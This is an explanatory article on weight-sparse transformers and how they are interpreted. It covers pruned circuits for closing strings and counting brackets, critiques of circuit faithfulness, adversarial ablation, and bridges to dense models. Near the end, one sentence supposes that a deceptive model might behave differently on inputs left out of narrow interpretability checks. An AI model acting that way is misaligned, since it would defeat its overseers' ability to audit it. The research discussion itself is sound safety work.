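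In the main comparison, Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss, for every task and at a range of target losses. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. A lower task loss was always possible with more edges.

Some of this gap comes from how the score works. The mask selects nodes, but the score counts edges, and in a dense model nearly every pair of nodes that could have an edge has one. Ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model but might have 15 in a sparse one, so a sparse circuit with 16 times fewer edges need not have 16 times fewer nodes. The number of edges is still a fair measure of the work of reading a circuit, because a complete explanation has to account for each one.

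The team also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance on the task collapsed. So this small set of nodes is enough to do the task when everything else is frozen at its average, and the model can't do the task well without it.

### Wider models and fewer weights

A comparison at one pretraining loss can't show what happens as models grow, so Gao and colleagues trained sparse models of various widths, with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights, and plotted pretraining loss against circuit size. The best available combinations of loss and circuit size form what they call the capability-interpretability frontier.

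Lowering L0, the number of nonzero weights, at a fixed width moves a model along this frontier, making its circuits smaller but raising its pretraining loss. Widening the model at a fixed number of layers moves the frontier itself. If L0 also stays constant, a wider model has both a lower pretraining loss and smaller circuits.

Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed adds only zeros, but it improves the model. Doubling the width doubles the number of neurons, so each neuron has half as many connections on average and is easier to read. It also quadruples the number of positions in each weight matrix, so training can produce many more wiring patterns. Gao and colleagues estimate that specifying which weights are nonzero takes on the order of $L_0 \log N$ bits, where $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights and $N$ is the total number of positions, so the pattern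 carries more information as $N$ grows. The extra zeros still use compute.

The circuits in this comparison average between about 500 and 4,000 edges. The circuits that people have read and drawn are much smaller, partly because the team picked tasks that looked simple and partly because it cleaned up the circuits by hand. Settings varied between experiments, so sizes from different comparisons aren't exactly comparable, but that variation can't explain a difference between nine edges and several hundred.

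### Closing a string in nine edges

The smallest published circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes strings. Given code such as `print("hello`, the model has to continue with `")`, and given `print('hello` it has to continue with `')`. The opening bracket and quote form one token, and so do the closing quote and bracket.

It starts at the opening quote. As OpenAI explains in its summary, the model represents a single quote in one residual channel and a double quote in another. The first MLP layer has two neurons that read these channels, one for each kind of quote. Both neurons write to the same two further channels, with the following results:

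| Channel | At a double quote | At a single quote | At most other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 985, the quote detector | positive | positive | near zero |
| 460, the quote-type classifier | positive | negative | near zero |

The first of these channels gives the position of the quote, and the second gives its type. The model needs both at the end of the string, which may be many tokens later.

An attention head in layer 10 copies the quote type to the last token. It reads its key from the quote detector and its value from the quote-type classifier. Its query is the same positive number at every position, so the head gives the most weight to tokens with a large key, and only the opening quote has one. Suppose the match between query and key is 6 at the quote and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. Attention exponentiates these matches and divides each by their sum. Since $e^6$ is about 403, the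 quote receives 403/(403 + 20), or about 95 per cent of the attention. The head's output is therefore almost exactly the quote's value, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. The head writes this output to channel 83 at the last token, and the output layer turns a positive number into `")` and a negative one into `')`.

This description accounts for all twelve nodes and nine edges. The MLP layer has six nodes: two channels it reads, two neurons and two channels it writes. The attention head has six more: the same two channels it reads (counted as separate nodes), one query, one key and one value channel, and channel 83, which it writes to. Each neuron has one edge in and two out, which makes six edges. The other three go into the head's key, into its value and out to channel 83. The query is constant, so it needs no edge. The count evidently leaves out the weights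 that link the first channels to the input tokens and channel 83 to the output scores.

Gao and colleagues say they are confident that this is how the model closes strings on the task. They also tested some of the claims on ordinary code. Replacing the head's query channel with a constant throughout the pretraining data raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. The constant is therefore a good but imperfect approximation, causing about 18 per cent of the increase that removing the query does. The activation that the head writes to channel 83 also keeps its meaning on ordinary code, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. However, the team chose this node as a good example and reports that some nodes in its circuits are less clean.

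### Counting brackets by taking an average

Closing a list is harder because the model has to know how deeply the current position is nested. The right continuation is `]` after `[5, 3` but `]]` after `[[5, 3`. Gao and colleagues extracted the circuit for this task from a second model, which anyone can download as OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. In layer 2, an attention head adds these together in one value channel, which is then active at every opening bracket. The head's query is almost zero, so no token matches better than any other and every token receives the same share of attention. For a context of $n$ tokens, in which the value channel has activation $v_i$ at token $i$, the output is the plain average

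$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

The head writes this average to residual channel 1249. The average is twice as large with two opening brackets as with one, so the size of the activation can indicate nesting depth.

The model then has to turn this graded signal into a choice between two tokens. A head in layer 4 does so with an attention sink, a learned number that competes with the real tokens for attention. Channel 1249 supplies the head's query, so a deeper list gives a stronger match. Imagine that only one token competes with the sink, that the sink has a strength of 10, and that the match is 7 in a flat list and 14 in a nested one. The token's share of attention is

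$$\frac{e^{7}}{e^{7}+e^{10}} \approx 0.05 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{e^{14}}{e^{14}+e^{10}} \approx 0.98$$

Doubling the query takes the head from almost off to almost fully on. When on, the head writes to a channel that makes the model output `]]`.

An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on how much text there is. This gives two predictions about how the model should fail. In the following invented example, each opening bracket contributes 1 and the threshold is at 0.075:

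| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Correct | Circuit's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | `]` | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]]` | `]` |

Both failures occur in the real model. Gao and colleagues put a comment containing an unmatched opening bracket on the line above a flat list, and the model closed the list with two brackets. They also lengthened nested lists, up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the activation of channel 1249 shrank and the probability of the correct double bracket fell with it, until a single bracket became more likely.

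These predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the low task loss is, because pruning optimised the circuit for low task loss but didn't use examples with stray brackets in comments or very long lists. The team also ran the long-list test on the unpruned model, so the failure can't be a side effect of pruning.

Gao and colleagues found that dense models of similar capability also make mistakes on long lists, which they take to mean that the failure isn't specific to weight-sparse training. The dense models may also count brackets by averaging, but nobody has traced the circuit they use, and other mechanisms could get worse with length too. There is some more general evidence that the two kinds of model behave alike. Largely the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models to predict, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models that started from different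 random weights.

The account of bracket counting required some manual simplification. Attention layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, and Gao and colleagues concluded that it mostly amplifies what layer 2 has already written. They removed layer 3 from the circuit and scaled up layer 2 to compensate. To check this, they replaced layer 3's contribution to the channel with a linear function of layer 2's and measured the loss on ordinary code. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero, so the linear function accounts for a little over four fifths of the contribution's effect. They made a similar simplification for a later MLP layer. They warn that this kind of rescaling can hide superposition, because it lets an analyst treat several nodes as one when they are doing slightly different things, but they think it is probably harmless here.

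### Following a variable in two hops

In another task, a variable called `current` starts as either a set or an empty string. Many lines later, the model has to follow the name with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. This is difficult because the later mention of `current` gives only the variable's name, while its type comes from a separate token, `set()`, that doesn't include the name.

The model appears to solve this with two attention heads. When it reads the assignment, a head in layer 4 copies the name `current` into the position of the `set()` token. At the later mention, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query, finds the position that carries the same name, and copies the type from there. Gao and colleagues describe this circuit more tentatively than the other two. They believe the algorithm is right because they inspected the circuit, but they call it only partially interpretable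 and don't report testing their explanation by predicting where the model would fail.

### Connections to the rest of the network

A circuit diagram leaves out the nodes that pruning removed, but they remain connected in the full model. If a neuron has many edges leading outside the circuit, it probably has other functions too, and other parts of the model can change its behavior. Gao and colleagues therefore count all the edges that join each circuit's components to the rest of the network, whether or not the circuit uses them.

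| Circuit | Components | Edges to the rest of the network | Could one trace it without task data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 4 | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Optimistic |
| Variable type | 7 | 100 | May be difficult |
| Counting brackets, main part | 6 | 283 | Likely difficult |
| Counting brackets, simplified away | 59 | a further 1,217 | |

The last column gives the team's own judgement on a broader goal than explaining chosen behaviours. If nodes had few enough edges, someone could find out what any node is for by following its connections, without first inventing a task and pruning the model for it. A safety reviewer would want this because the behaviours that matter most may be ones nobody has thought to write a task for.

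For string closing this looks feasible, since one could work through 41 edges in an afternoon, although 32 of them lead to something other than closing strings. The bracket circuit, which decides between one bracket and two, is only modestly harder, but its six main channels have 283 edges, or about 47 each compared with 10 each for string closing. The simplified drawing of it shows four edges. Including the 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that the team left out of its account brings the total to 1,500 edges.

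### What is still hard to read

Gao and colleagues report that weight-sparse models mix concepts much less than dense models do, but that a concept is often still spread over several nodes that also do other things, especially in the more complex tasks. They suggest that a little superposition across small groups of nodes may be advantageous, in which case training will keep producing it, or that the models may not be wide enough. Their models have thousands of channels, while typical sparse autoencoders have millions of directions.

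*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examines how much of such a model is readable without choosing a task. The method selects nonzero MLP weights at random, sets each one to zero, and finds the positions in text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then proposes short Python functions to predict when the weight matters, such as one that checks whether the current token is `import` or `from`. To test a function, the method removes the weight everywhere and restores it only where the function returns true. This must recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, while restoring the weight only at the other positions must recover no more than 25 per cent. The result must also hold reliably on ten samples of text that the language model never saw.

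About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in one of the Python models passed, and roughly a quarter of those with a large effect on the loss. This model had no dense twin, but in a smaller pair of models trained on children's stories, 9.6 per cent passed in the sparse model and 1.5 per cent in the dense one. Sparsity helps, but most nonzero weights still have no short description of this kind. The true share that can be described briefly may be higher, because the functions use only a few neighbouring tokens and can't easily express a condition such as "inside an open string". However, the description of a weight that passes explains when the weight matters, but not what it does.

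The same work shows that a node can contain more structure than its obvious label suggests. An analyst would naturally call one neuron in the Python model a digit detector because it is active mainly on numbers. Several of its nine nonzero input weights respond to numbers of a particular length, such as one, two or three digits.

Many activations also carry information in their size, so explaining a node can take more than describing when it is on. Channel 1249 in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels, for positions outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested one. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, so that a head favours recent tokens. To test how common this is, Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values and measured the task loss. Many circuits tolerated this, but not all did. The results were noisy, but at a fixed model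 size, circuits tolerated the restriction better when the model had more nonzero weights, which also made the circuits larger. Training for fewer edges may therefore shift some of the complexity into the activations, which the edge count doesn't measure.

Finally, reading a circuit takes a lot of human work. Gao and colleagues spent roughly one researcher-day on each of these three, which included removing leftover nodes by hand and testing the description of each node with patching experiments. They had chosen these circuits because they looked simple, and the tasks themselves were already simple. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented on their announcement post to ask how the approach would scale to circuitry such as a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

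Gao and colleagues expect that complex behaviours in more capable models would produce extremely large circuits even in the best case, because the units of explanation are so small. They hope that other AI systems could do most of the interpretation, working from the sparse circuits. They also allow that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

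## Whether the small circuits describe what the model does

Pruning searches for the fewest nodes that give a low task loss when all other nodes are held at fixed values. It doesn't compare the pruned model's internal computation with the full model's, so it could find a circuit that solves the task in a way the full model doesn't. In 2026, Jacob Drori, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, checked for this in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* by training and pruning his own weight-sparse models.

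### A replication on simple stories

Drori trained four two-layer transformers, each on 2 billion tokens from a collection called SimpleStories.

| Residual channels | Share of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | all (dense) | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

He pruned them on three tasks. In the first, the model chooses the pronoun that fits a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he". The second is a simplified version of indirect object identification, a standard test in interpretability research. The prompt names two people, as in "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", and the pronoun must fit the first. In the third, the model decides whether a short sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark.

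Drori mostly reproduced the main result. At the same task loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on both pronoun tasks. On the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. Drori counted nodes, so his comparison doesn't test the sixteenfold difference in edges that Gao and colleagues reported.

The circuits also looked readable. In one, a node in the second layer is positive if the first person is female and negative if male, and it lowers the score for "him". The information about gender comes from an attention head that attends mostly to the start of the prompt, where the first name is.

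### A small circuit for a nonsense task

Drori then changed the pronoun task so that the required answers made no sense. The next word had to be "is" after a prompt about a man and "when" after a prompt about a woman, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Ordinary stories don't contain this pattern, so the full model presumably has no mechanism for it. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a task loss below 0.05, which means it gave the required word a probability above 95 per cent.

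The real pronoun task needs only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size partly distinguishes the two tasks. But the nonsense circuit's 30 nodes are still very few, and someone who saw only its size and loss would have concluded that the model had learned the task. Drori also cites earlier studies in which similar masks achieved good results on vision tasks using networks with random weights.

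### Parts that do a different job after pruning

One of the pronoun circuits lacks a step that the full model performs. In the full model, an attention head attends from the last token to the name. The circuit uses the same head but none of its query or key channels. Without them, all tokens get the same attention score, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the prompt.

The circuit works anyway, because pruning kept only value channels that are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. For example, if the value is 8 at the name and 0 at the other seven tokens, the average is 1, which is enough to pass on the gender. A reader of this circuit would wrongly conclude that the model does not attend selectively to the name.

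The bracket-counting circuit described earlier also contains a head with even attention, but this does not seem to be the same artefact. Gao and colleagues showed that the unpruned model fails on long lists just as averaging predicts, and pruning can't have caused that failure.

Drori also found nodes whose meaning changes. One is negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full model. This can happen because a node adds up its inputs and pruning removes some of them. The following invented numbers would produce the same change:

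| Name | Input that pruning keeps | Input that pruning removes | Node in the full model | Node in the pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Male | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

In this case the node still separates the two genders, but two other nodes changed more. In the pruned model, one indicates the first person's gender at the last token, while in the full model its activation there doesn't depend on the first name. The other detects questions only after pruning. An analyst who labeled nodes by their activations in the pruned model would mislabel all three.

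### The wrong rule for the pronoun

The prompts that Drori used to prune for the two-person task always contained one man and one woman. On such prompts, choosing the pronoun that fits the first person gives the same answer as choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second person. The two rules give different answers only when both people have the same gender. For example, if Leo goes to the shop and Alex urges somebody, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

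The model with 3,072 channels was right on 89 per cent of mixed prompts and 81 per cent of same-gender prompts. The second rule would get every same-gender prompt wrong, so the full model must mostly be using the first rule.

Drori pruned this model 100 times, changing only the random starting mask and the order of the data, and kept the 77 runs that reached a task loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, so they had captured only the wrong rule. The full model may contain something like this rule as a secondary mechanism, which would fit its lower score on same-gender prompts. Even so, anyone who used one of these circuits to predict the model's behaviour on new prompts would usually predict the opposite of what the model does.

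The different outcomes are themselves a problem, because a researcher who prunes once, gets a low loss and draws the circuit cannot tell which kind of circuit it is.

### How normalisation helps a small circuit

Drori suspects that the last normalisation step makes circuits look better than they are. This step divides the residual stream by its root mean square before the model computes its output scores. Suppose the root mean square is 10 in the full model and many nodes together contribute 10 toward the right answer, so that 1 remains after the division. A circuit that keeps only a few of these nodes might contribute 0.5. But if pruning has also removed most of the other activity, the root mean square might be 0.5 too, and the division would again give 1, from a twentieth of the original contribution.

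To prevent this, Drori recorded the divisors from the full model and used them in the pruned one. The circuit in the example would then contribute 0.5/10, or 0.05, and would need far more nodes to reach the same score. The real circuits did become much larger at any given loss.

It is less clear that the circuits became more faithful. Circuits found with fixed divisors did better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so lucky or unlucky settings might explain the disagreement.

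### How far the criticism reaches

Drori blames the pruning method and says that his results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. A sparse model could have simple internal mechanisms even if pruning sometimes finds something else.

His pruning also differs from the original in setting removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. He chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, though one commenter on his post had generally found that averages did. In hindsight he thinks averages may have given more faithful circuits, although the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" would then have had about 100 nodes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* identifies six ways in which ablation experiments often differ, and finds in three published circuits that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to these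 details.

We therefore can't tell from Drori's figures how often the circuits that Gao and colleagues found are wrong. But mean ablation doesn't rule out the same failures. A head whose queries and keys are fixed at their averages also spreads its attention evenly, and a node that loses the variation in one of its inputs can also change its meaning.

It is unclear whether the sixteenfold difference would hold under a stricter method. Drori proposes finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning procedure to satisfy it, and comparing sparse and dense models again. He tried one such measure, in which he ablated each node separately, ranked the nodes by how much the task loss rose, and checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit he looked at scored poorly, but the missing nodes were often active on nearly everything and had no apparent meaning. Drori suspects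 that they mostly keep the other activations in their usual range, as a constant would, so he doesn't fully trust this measure either.

Post-hoc methods can go wrong in a similar way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a tool that replaces parts of a dense model with more readable components. In a toy model whose true circuit is known, the tool matched the model's outputs but represented a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts. The resulting explanation did not show how the model reached those outputs.

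### Mean ablation and causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues discuss causal scrubbing, a stricter standard that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. In Gao and colleagues' summary, an explanation has to meet two conditions.

If the explanation treats two activations of a node inside the circuit as having the same meaning, one condition is that swapping one for the other must not hurt performance. Suppose someone claims that a neuron is above a certain threshold exactly when the current token is a variable that contains a string. If the claim is right, replacing any value above the threshold with any other such value that the neuron normally takes must not hurt performance.

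The other condition applies to nodes outside the circuit. If they are irrelevant, each can take any value it had in the pretraining data without affecting the circuit. Mean ablation is a weaker test because it tries only the average value. For example, a removed node might be +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and a neuron in the circuit might add it to another input of 0.5 before applying ReLU. With the removed node at its average of 0, the neuron always outputs 0.5. With values from real data, it outputs 1.5 half the time and 0 the other half, so it depends on the removed node in a way that mean ablation does not detect.

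The circuits that Gao and colleagues found don't meet the standard. Some, but far from all, satisfy the first condition. In early trials, the second condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Gao and colleagues write that full confidence in their circuits will ultimately require some variant of causal scrubbing.

They nevertheless argue that mean ablation loses relatively little. One objection is that fixing many nodes at their averages can produce combinations of activations that never occur in practice. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the removed nodes, and that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so any error should make circuits look worse than they are. Another objection is that averages remove variation the model may need. They say that their reverse test, which ablated only the circuit, reduces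 this risk.

The first reply is convincing only for an ablation picked at random. Pruning searches through a huge number of masks and keeps one with a low loss, so it can find the rare cases in which unnatural activations help. Drori's nonsense circuit seems to be one of them. The reverse ablation shows that the full model depends on those nodes, but not that they do the same thing there as in the circuit.

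### Ablating at random or against an adversary

Another commenter on Drori's post, who works on splitting a model's weights into simpler components, reports similar problems in that work. The commenter argues that in a large network one can nearly always find a set of nodes whose effects cancel in the way needed to produce a chosen answer. Such cancellation can make the usual test misleading. Suppose, for example, that the score for a word is the sum of 1 from the circuit, 5 from node A and −5 from node B.

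| Nodes ablated | Score for the word |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A and B | 1 |
| Only A | −4 |
| Only B | 6 |

Pruning tests only the case in which both nodes are missing, and on that basis leaves both out of the circuit. With $n$ nodes outside the circuit, there are $2^n$ combinations to ablate, and the usual method checks only one. A more thorough test would ablate random combinations, or search adversarially for the one that does the most damage. If the excluded nodes are irrelevant, the output should hardly change.

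In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) used both kinds of ablation to analyse a dense language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into 38,912 simple components and trained a second network to estimate which components matter for each token. It had to be possible to remove the others, completely or partly, in any combination. The adversary used gradient ascent to adjust the ablations step by step and make the output as wrong as possible.

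This requirement would rule out the nonsense circuit if it were applied to pruned circuits. One permitted combination ablates nothing, which leaves the full model, and the full model is unlikely to continue "when rita went to the woods" with "when". The wrong pronoun rule might be harder to catch, because the full model and the faulty circuit give the same answer on prompts with one man and one woman. The test might also need prompts on which the two rules differ.

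An adversary can also be too strong. Braun and colleagues used the KL divergence to measure how far the output moved from the full model's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

| Steps the adversary may take | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

They describe their decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160. They also doubt that complete robustness is desirable. One reason, according to the commenter, is that an unrestricted adversary can exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit. The commenter's team therefore makes the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs, so it can't tailor them to each input. Researchers who use this test still have to decide how hard the adversary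 may search, and whether a circuit passes can depend on that decision.

### Testing single weights without a chosen task

In the study of individual parameters described earlier, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model instead of pruning it, so there is no large set of missing nodes whose effects could cancel. They then test a short function meant to predict where in a text the weight matters.

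Two quantities show whether such a function $f$ is right. Let $L_{\text{full}}$ be the loss of the intact model and $L_{\text{removed}}$ the loss without the weight. $L_f$ is the loss when the weight is present only where $f$ is true, and $L_{\neg f}$ the loss when it is present only where $f$ is false. Recovery $r$ and inverse $v$ are then

$$r = 1-\frac{L_f-L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{full}}} \qquad\qquad v = 1-\frac{L_{\neg f}-L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{full}}}$$

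Suppose that removing the weight raises the loss by 0.00040. Restoring it only where $f$ is true leaves an increase of 0.00004, so the recovery $r$ is 0.9. Restoring it only where $f$ is false leaves an increase of 0.00036, so the inverse $v$ is 0.1. A good function has high recovery and a low inverse, so the score is the smaller of $r$ and $1-v$, which here is 0.9. The weight passes if its score is at least 0.75.

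The function may be true at no more than half of all positions. Without this limit, a function that is nearly always true would have high recovery without explaining anything. A function that picks half the positions at random has a recovery and an inverse of about 0.5, so its score is also about 0.5 and it fails.

A weight can still pass the threshold by chance on one sample of text, so the strictest count uses the ten samples mentioned earlier.

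| Model | Type | Nonzero weights that passed the strictest count |
|---|---|---|
| Python model from Gao and colleagues | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small general language model | Dense | 0.4% |

According to the abstract, 12 to 31 per cent of weights have a short description. This range evidently comes from a more lenient count than the strictest one, which gives 9.6 to 15.0 per cent. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, apparently another version of the same study, reports 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones. These figures match the rates from a single check on new text.

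The stricter count lowers all the rates but widens the gap between the sparse and dense models. The worse sparse model has about twice the rate of the better dense one with the single check, and more than six times the rate with the strictest count. The gap widens because much of what looked readable in the dense model, Pythia-70m, depended on the particular text sampled. When the text changes, 85 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores between weights remains in the sparse models, compared with 47 per cent in Pythia-70m.

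Some connections in a dense model may have no useful function to describe. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, reports that removing the least effective 70 per cent of the connections it studied raised a trained transformer's loss by only 0.01. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, so choosing the largest would not have identified those that matter.

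The rates also depend on which language model writes the descriptions and what form they take. Stronger language models found more, and changing the language model moved the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same. The form mattered for one weight in the string-closing circuit, which reduces the tendency to predict a closing quote while the string is still open. Functions of the current token alone scored −0.98 at best, because that token doesn't reveal whether a quote opens or closes a string. Allowing functions to also use up to eight earlier tokens raised the score to 0.83.

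Like the digit detector, a neuron in Drori's sparse model has more structure than its label suggests. It looks like a detector for verbs of speech, such as "said" and "whispered". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 of its 86 nonzero input weights with the strongest effects. Six respond to verbs of speech. Three lower the neuron's activation on verbs of thought, such as "believed", and one lowers it on words like "would". Seven respond to punctuation, and the last three have narrower roles.

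A passing score shows when a weight matters, but not what it computes. For example, the score for the weight that matters at `import` and `from` doesn't show which next token the weight makes more likely, or which other weights it works with. The test therefore supports the claim that many parts of a sparse model are specialised, which pruning alone can't establish, but it can't confirm a whole circuit.

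### Models that may have no short description

Even if every weight passed, the combined description would be more than 40 times as long as the model itself. The typical function for the Python model is 186 characters long, so describing a model with 900,000 nonzero weights would take about 167 million characters. The weights themselves take up 3.6 million bytes at four bytes each.

A wider objection is that a capable model may have no short description. A person can only understand an explanation that is much smaller than the model, and such an explanation exists only if the behaviour follows from relatively few rules. Much of what a language model learns may be a huge number of facts, exceptions and weak tendencies, each of which improves its predictions slightly. An explanation short enough to read would have to leave out most of these, which would make it inaccurate. Dan Hendrycks and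 Laura Hiscott criticise the field in *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*, a May 2025 commentary cited by Yan and colleagues. Gao and colleagues themselves accept that capable models may defy simple description, which they say would limit the promise of ambitious mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

One reply is that safety work may not need a complete description. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse counterpart of a dense model only on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those involving deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. This could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and would take much less work than explaining everything the model does. But Drori's wrong pronoun rule came from pruning on a narrow range of prompts, and a deceptive model might behave differently on the inputs that nobody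 included.

Gao and colleagues also hope that the same circuit patterns recur in sparse and dense models of all sizes, so that researchers could learn the patterns in readable models and then look for them in larger ones. So far they offer only preliminary evidence, mainly that sparse and dense models predict the same tokens poorly. They also expect automated interpretation to help. An explanation too long for any person to read could then still be useful, but someone would have to decide how far to trust the system that reads it.

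It may also be enough to explain one prediction at a time. Braun and colleagues found that an average token needed only 205 of the roughly 10,000 components in use, or about 2 per cent, which is a long but manageable list. However, when they kept only the components marked as important, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached that loss after 8 to 12 per cent of its training compute, so the short list misses most of what the model gained from the remaining 90 per cent or so. Better methods may recover some of this, unless it consists of detail that can't be reduced to a short list.

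## Making existing dense models sparser: bridges and sparse attention

A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an equally capable dense one, and its circuits explain only that model. The models people use are dense, so researchers have tried to get some of the same structure from existing dense models by training sparse counterparts to them, cutting links between tokens in their attention heads, or rewriting their weights as products of sparse matrices.

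### Coupling a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues start from a trained dense model and train a weight-sparse model with the same number of layers alongside it. Before each attention block and each MLP block, a bridge translates between the two residual streams. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. The encoder is a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest values, and the decoder is a linear map.

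A bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder whose dictionary is the sparse model's residual stream. An ordinary sparse autoencoder lists the concepts at one layer but doesn't show how the model computes them from the concepts a layer earlier. With bridges, the sparse model's few weights connect the concepts in one layer to those in the next.

The sparse model still learns to predict the next token, but three more loss terms tie it to the dense model. Let $h_i^{d}$ and $h_i^{s}$ be the dense and sparse streams just before block $i$, counting from 0, and let $f_i$ and $g_i$ be the encoder and decoder there. One term penalises translation errors in both directions:

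$$\sum_i \Big[\mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{d}),\,h_i^{s}\big)+\mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{s}),\,h_i^{d}\big)\Big]$$

NMSE is the normalised mean squared error, which measures the error relative to the size of the target. A low value doesn't guarantee a good translation, because a small mistake in a direction that later blocks rely on can change the output a lot. The other two terms measure the effect on the output:

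$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{d},\,S_i(f_i(h_i^{d}))\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{d},\,D_i(g_i(h_i^{s}))\big)$$

$y^{d}$ is the dense model's normal output, $S_i$ runs the sparse model from block $i$ to the end, and $D_i$ does the same with the dense model. In the $i = 3$ term of the left-hand sum, the dense model runs its first three blocks, the encoder translates the result, and the sparse model runs the remaining blocks. The final prediction should match $y^{d}$. The right-hand sum covers runs that start in the sparse model and finish in the dense one.

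A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to choose which model runs each block. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on all of them, but their loss covers only runs that switch models once.

### Steering the dense model through the sparse one

If the translation works, changing a readable node in the sparse model should correspond to a predictable change in the dense one. To test this, Gao and colleagues pruned the sparse model for a task and picked by hand a channel that mattered for the task and seemed to encode a recognisable feature. They measured how its activation differed between the two prompts in a pair, and used the decoder to turn this difference into a change in the dense model's activations:

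$$\Delta h^{d}=\alpha\,(x_{\text{other}}-x_{\text{given}})\,r$$

The sparse channel's activation is $x_{\text{given}}$ on the prompt the model receives and $x_{\text{other}}$ on its pair. The decoder row $r$ holds one number for each dense channel, rescaled because the two streams differ in size. The steering strength $\alpha$ runs from 0, for no change, to 1. Suppose the sparse channel's activation is 3 for a double quote and −3 for a single quote, and $r$ begins (0.2, −0.1). Steering a double-quoted prompt at half strength adds $-3r$ to the dense activations, so the first two dense channels change by −0.6 and 0.3.

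Both tests used the same four-layer dense model but different sparse counterparts. In one test, the prompt contained a string opened with a double quote, and the channel encoded the quote type. Steering the channel towards its single-quote value steeply raised the probability that the dense model would close the string with a single quote.

The other test concerned the end of a line of code, where the model should produce a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. The chosen channel was strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. On prompts ending in `return True`, steering towards the `while True` value made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker than for quotes. Gao and colleagues consider the weaker effect consistent with having edited only part of the dense model's representation of the line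 type.

The tests show that a bridge can find directions in the dense model that influence the expected output, but not that the dense model computes quote type the way the sparse one does. The loss terms compare the two models only at the boundaries between blocks, so within a block the dense model could use many heads to do what the sparse model does with one. In their summary, Gao and colleagues call the results on dense models preliminary.

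Bridges also leave sparse training expensive, because a sparse model that matches a frontier model on all text would have to be about as capable. Gao and colleagues therefore propose training the sparse model to reproduce what the dense model does only on a narrow range of inputs that matter for safety, though they accept that this might not fully explain a frontier model's behaviour. Their bridges connect small models trained on Python code, which offer little opportunity to study deception or refusal.

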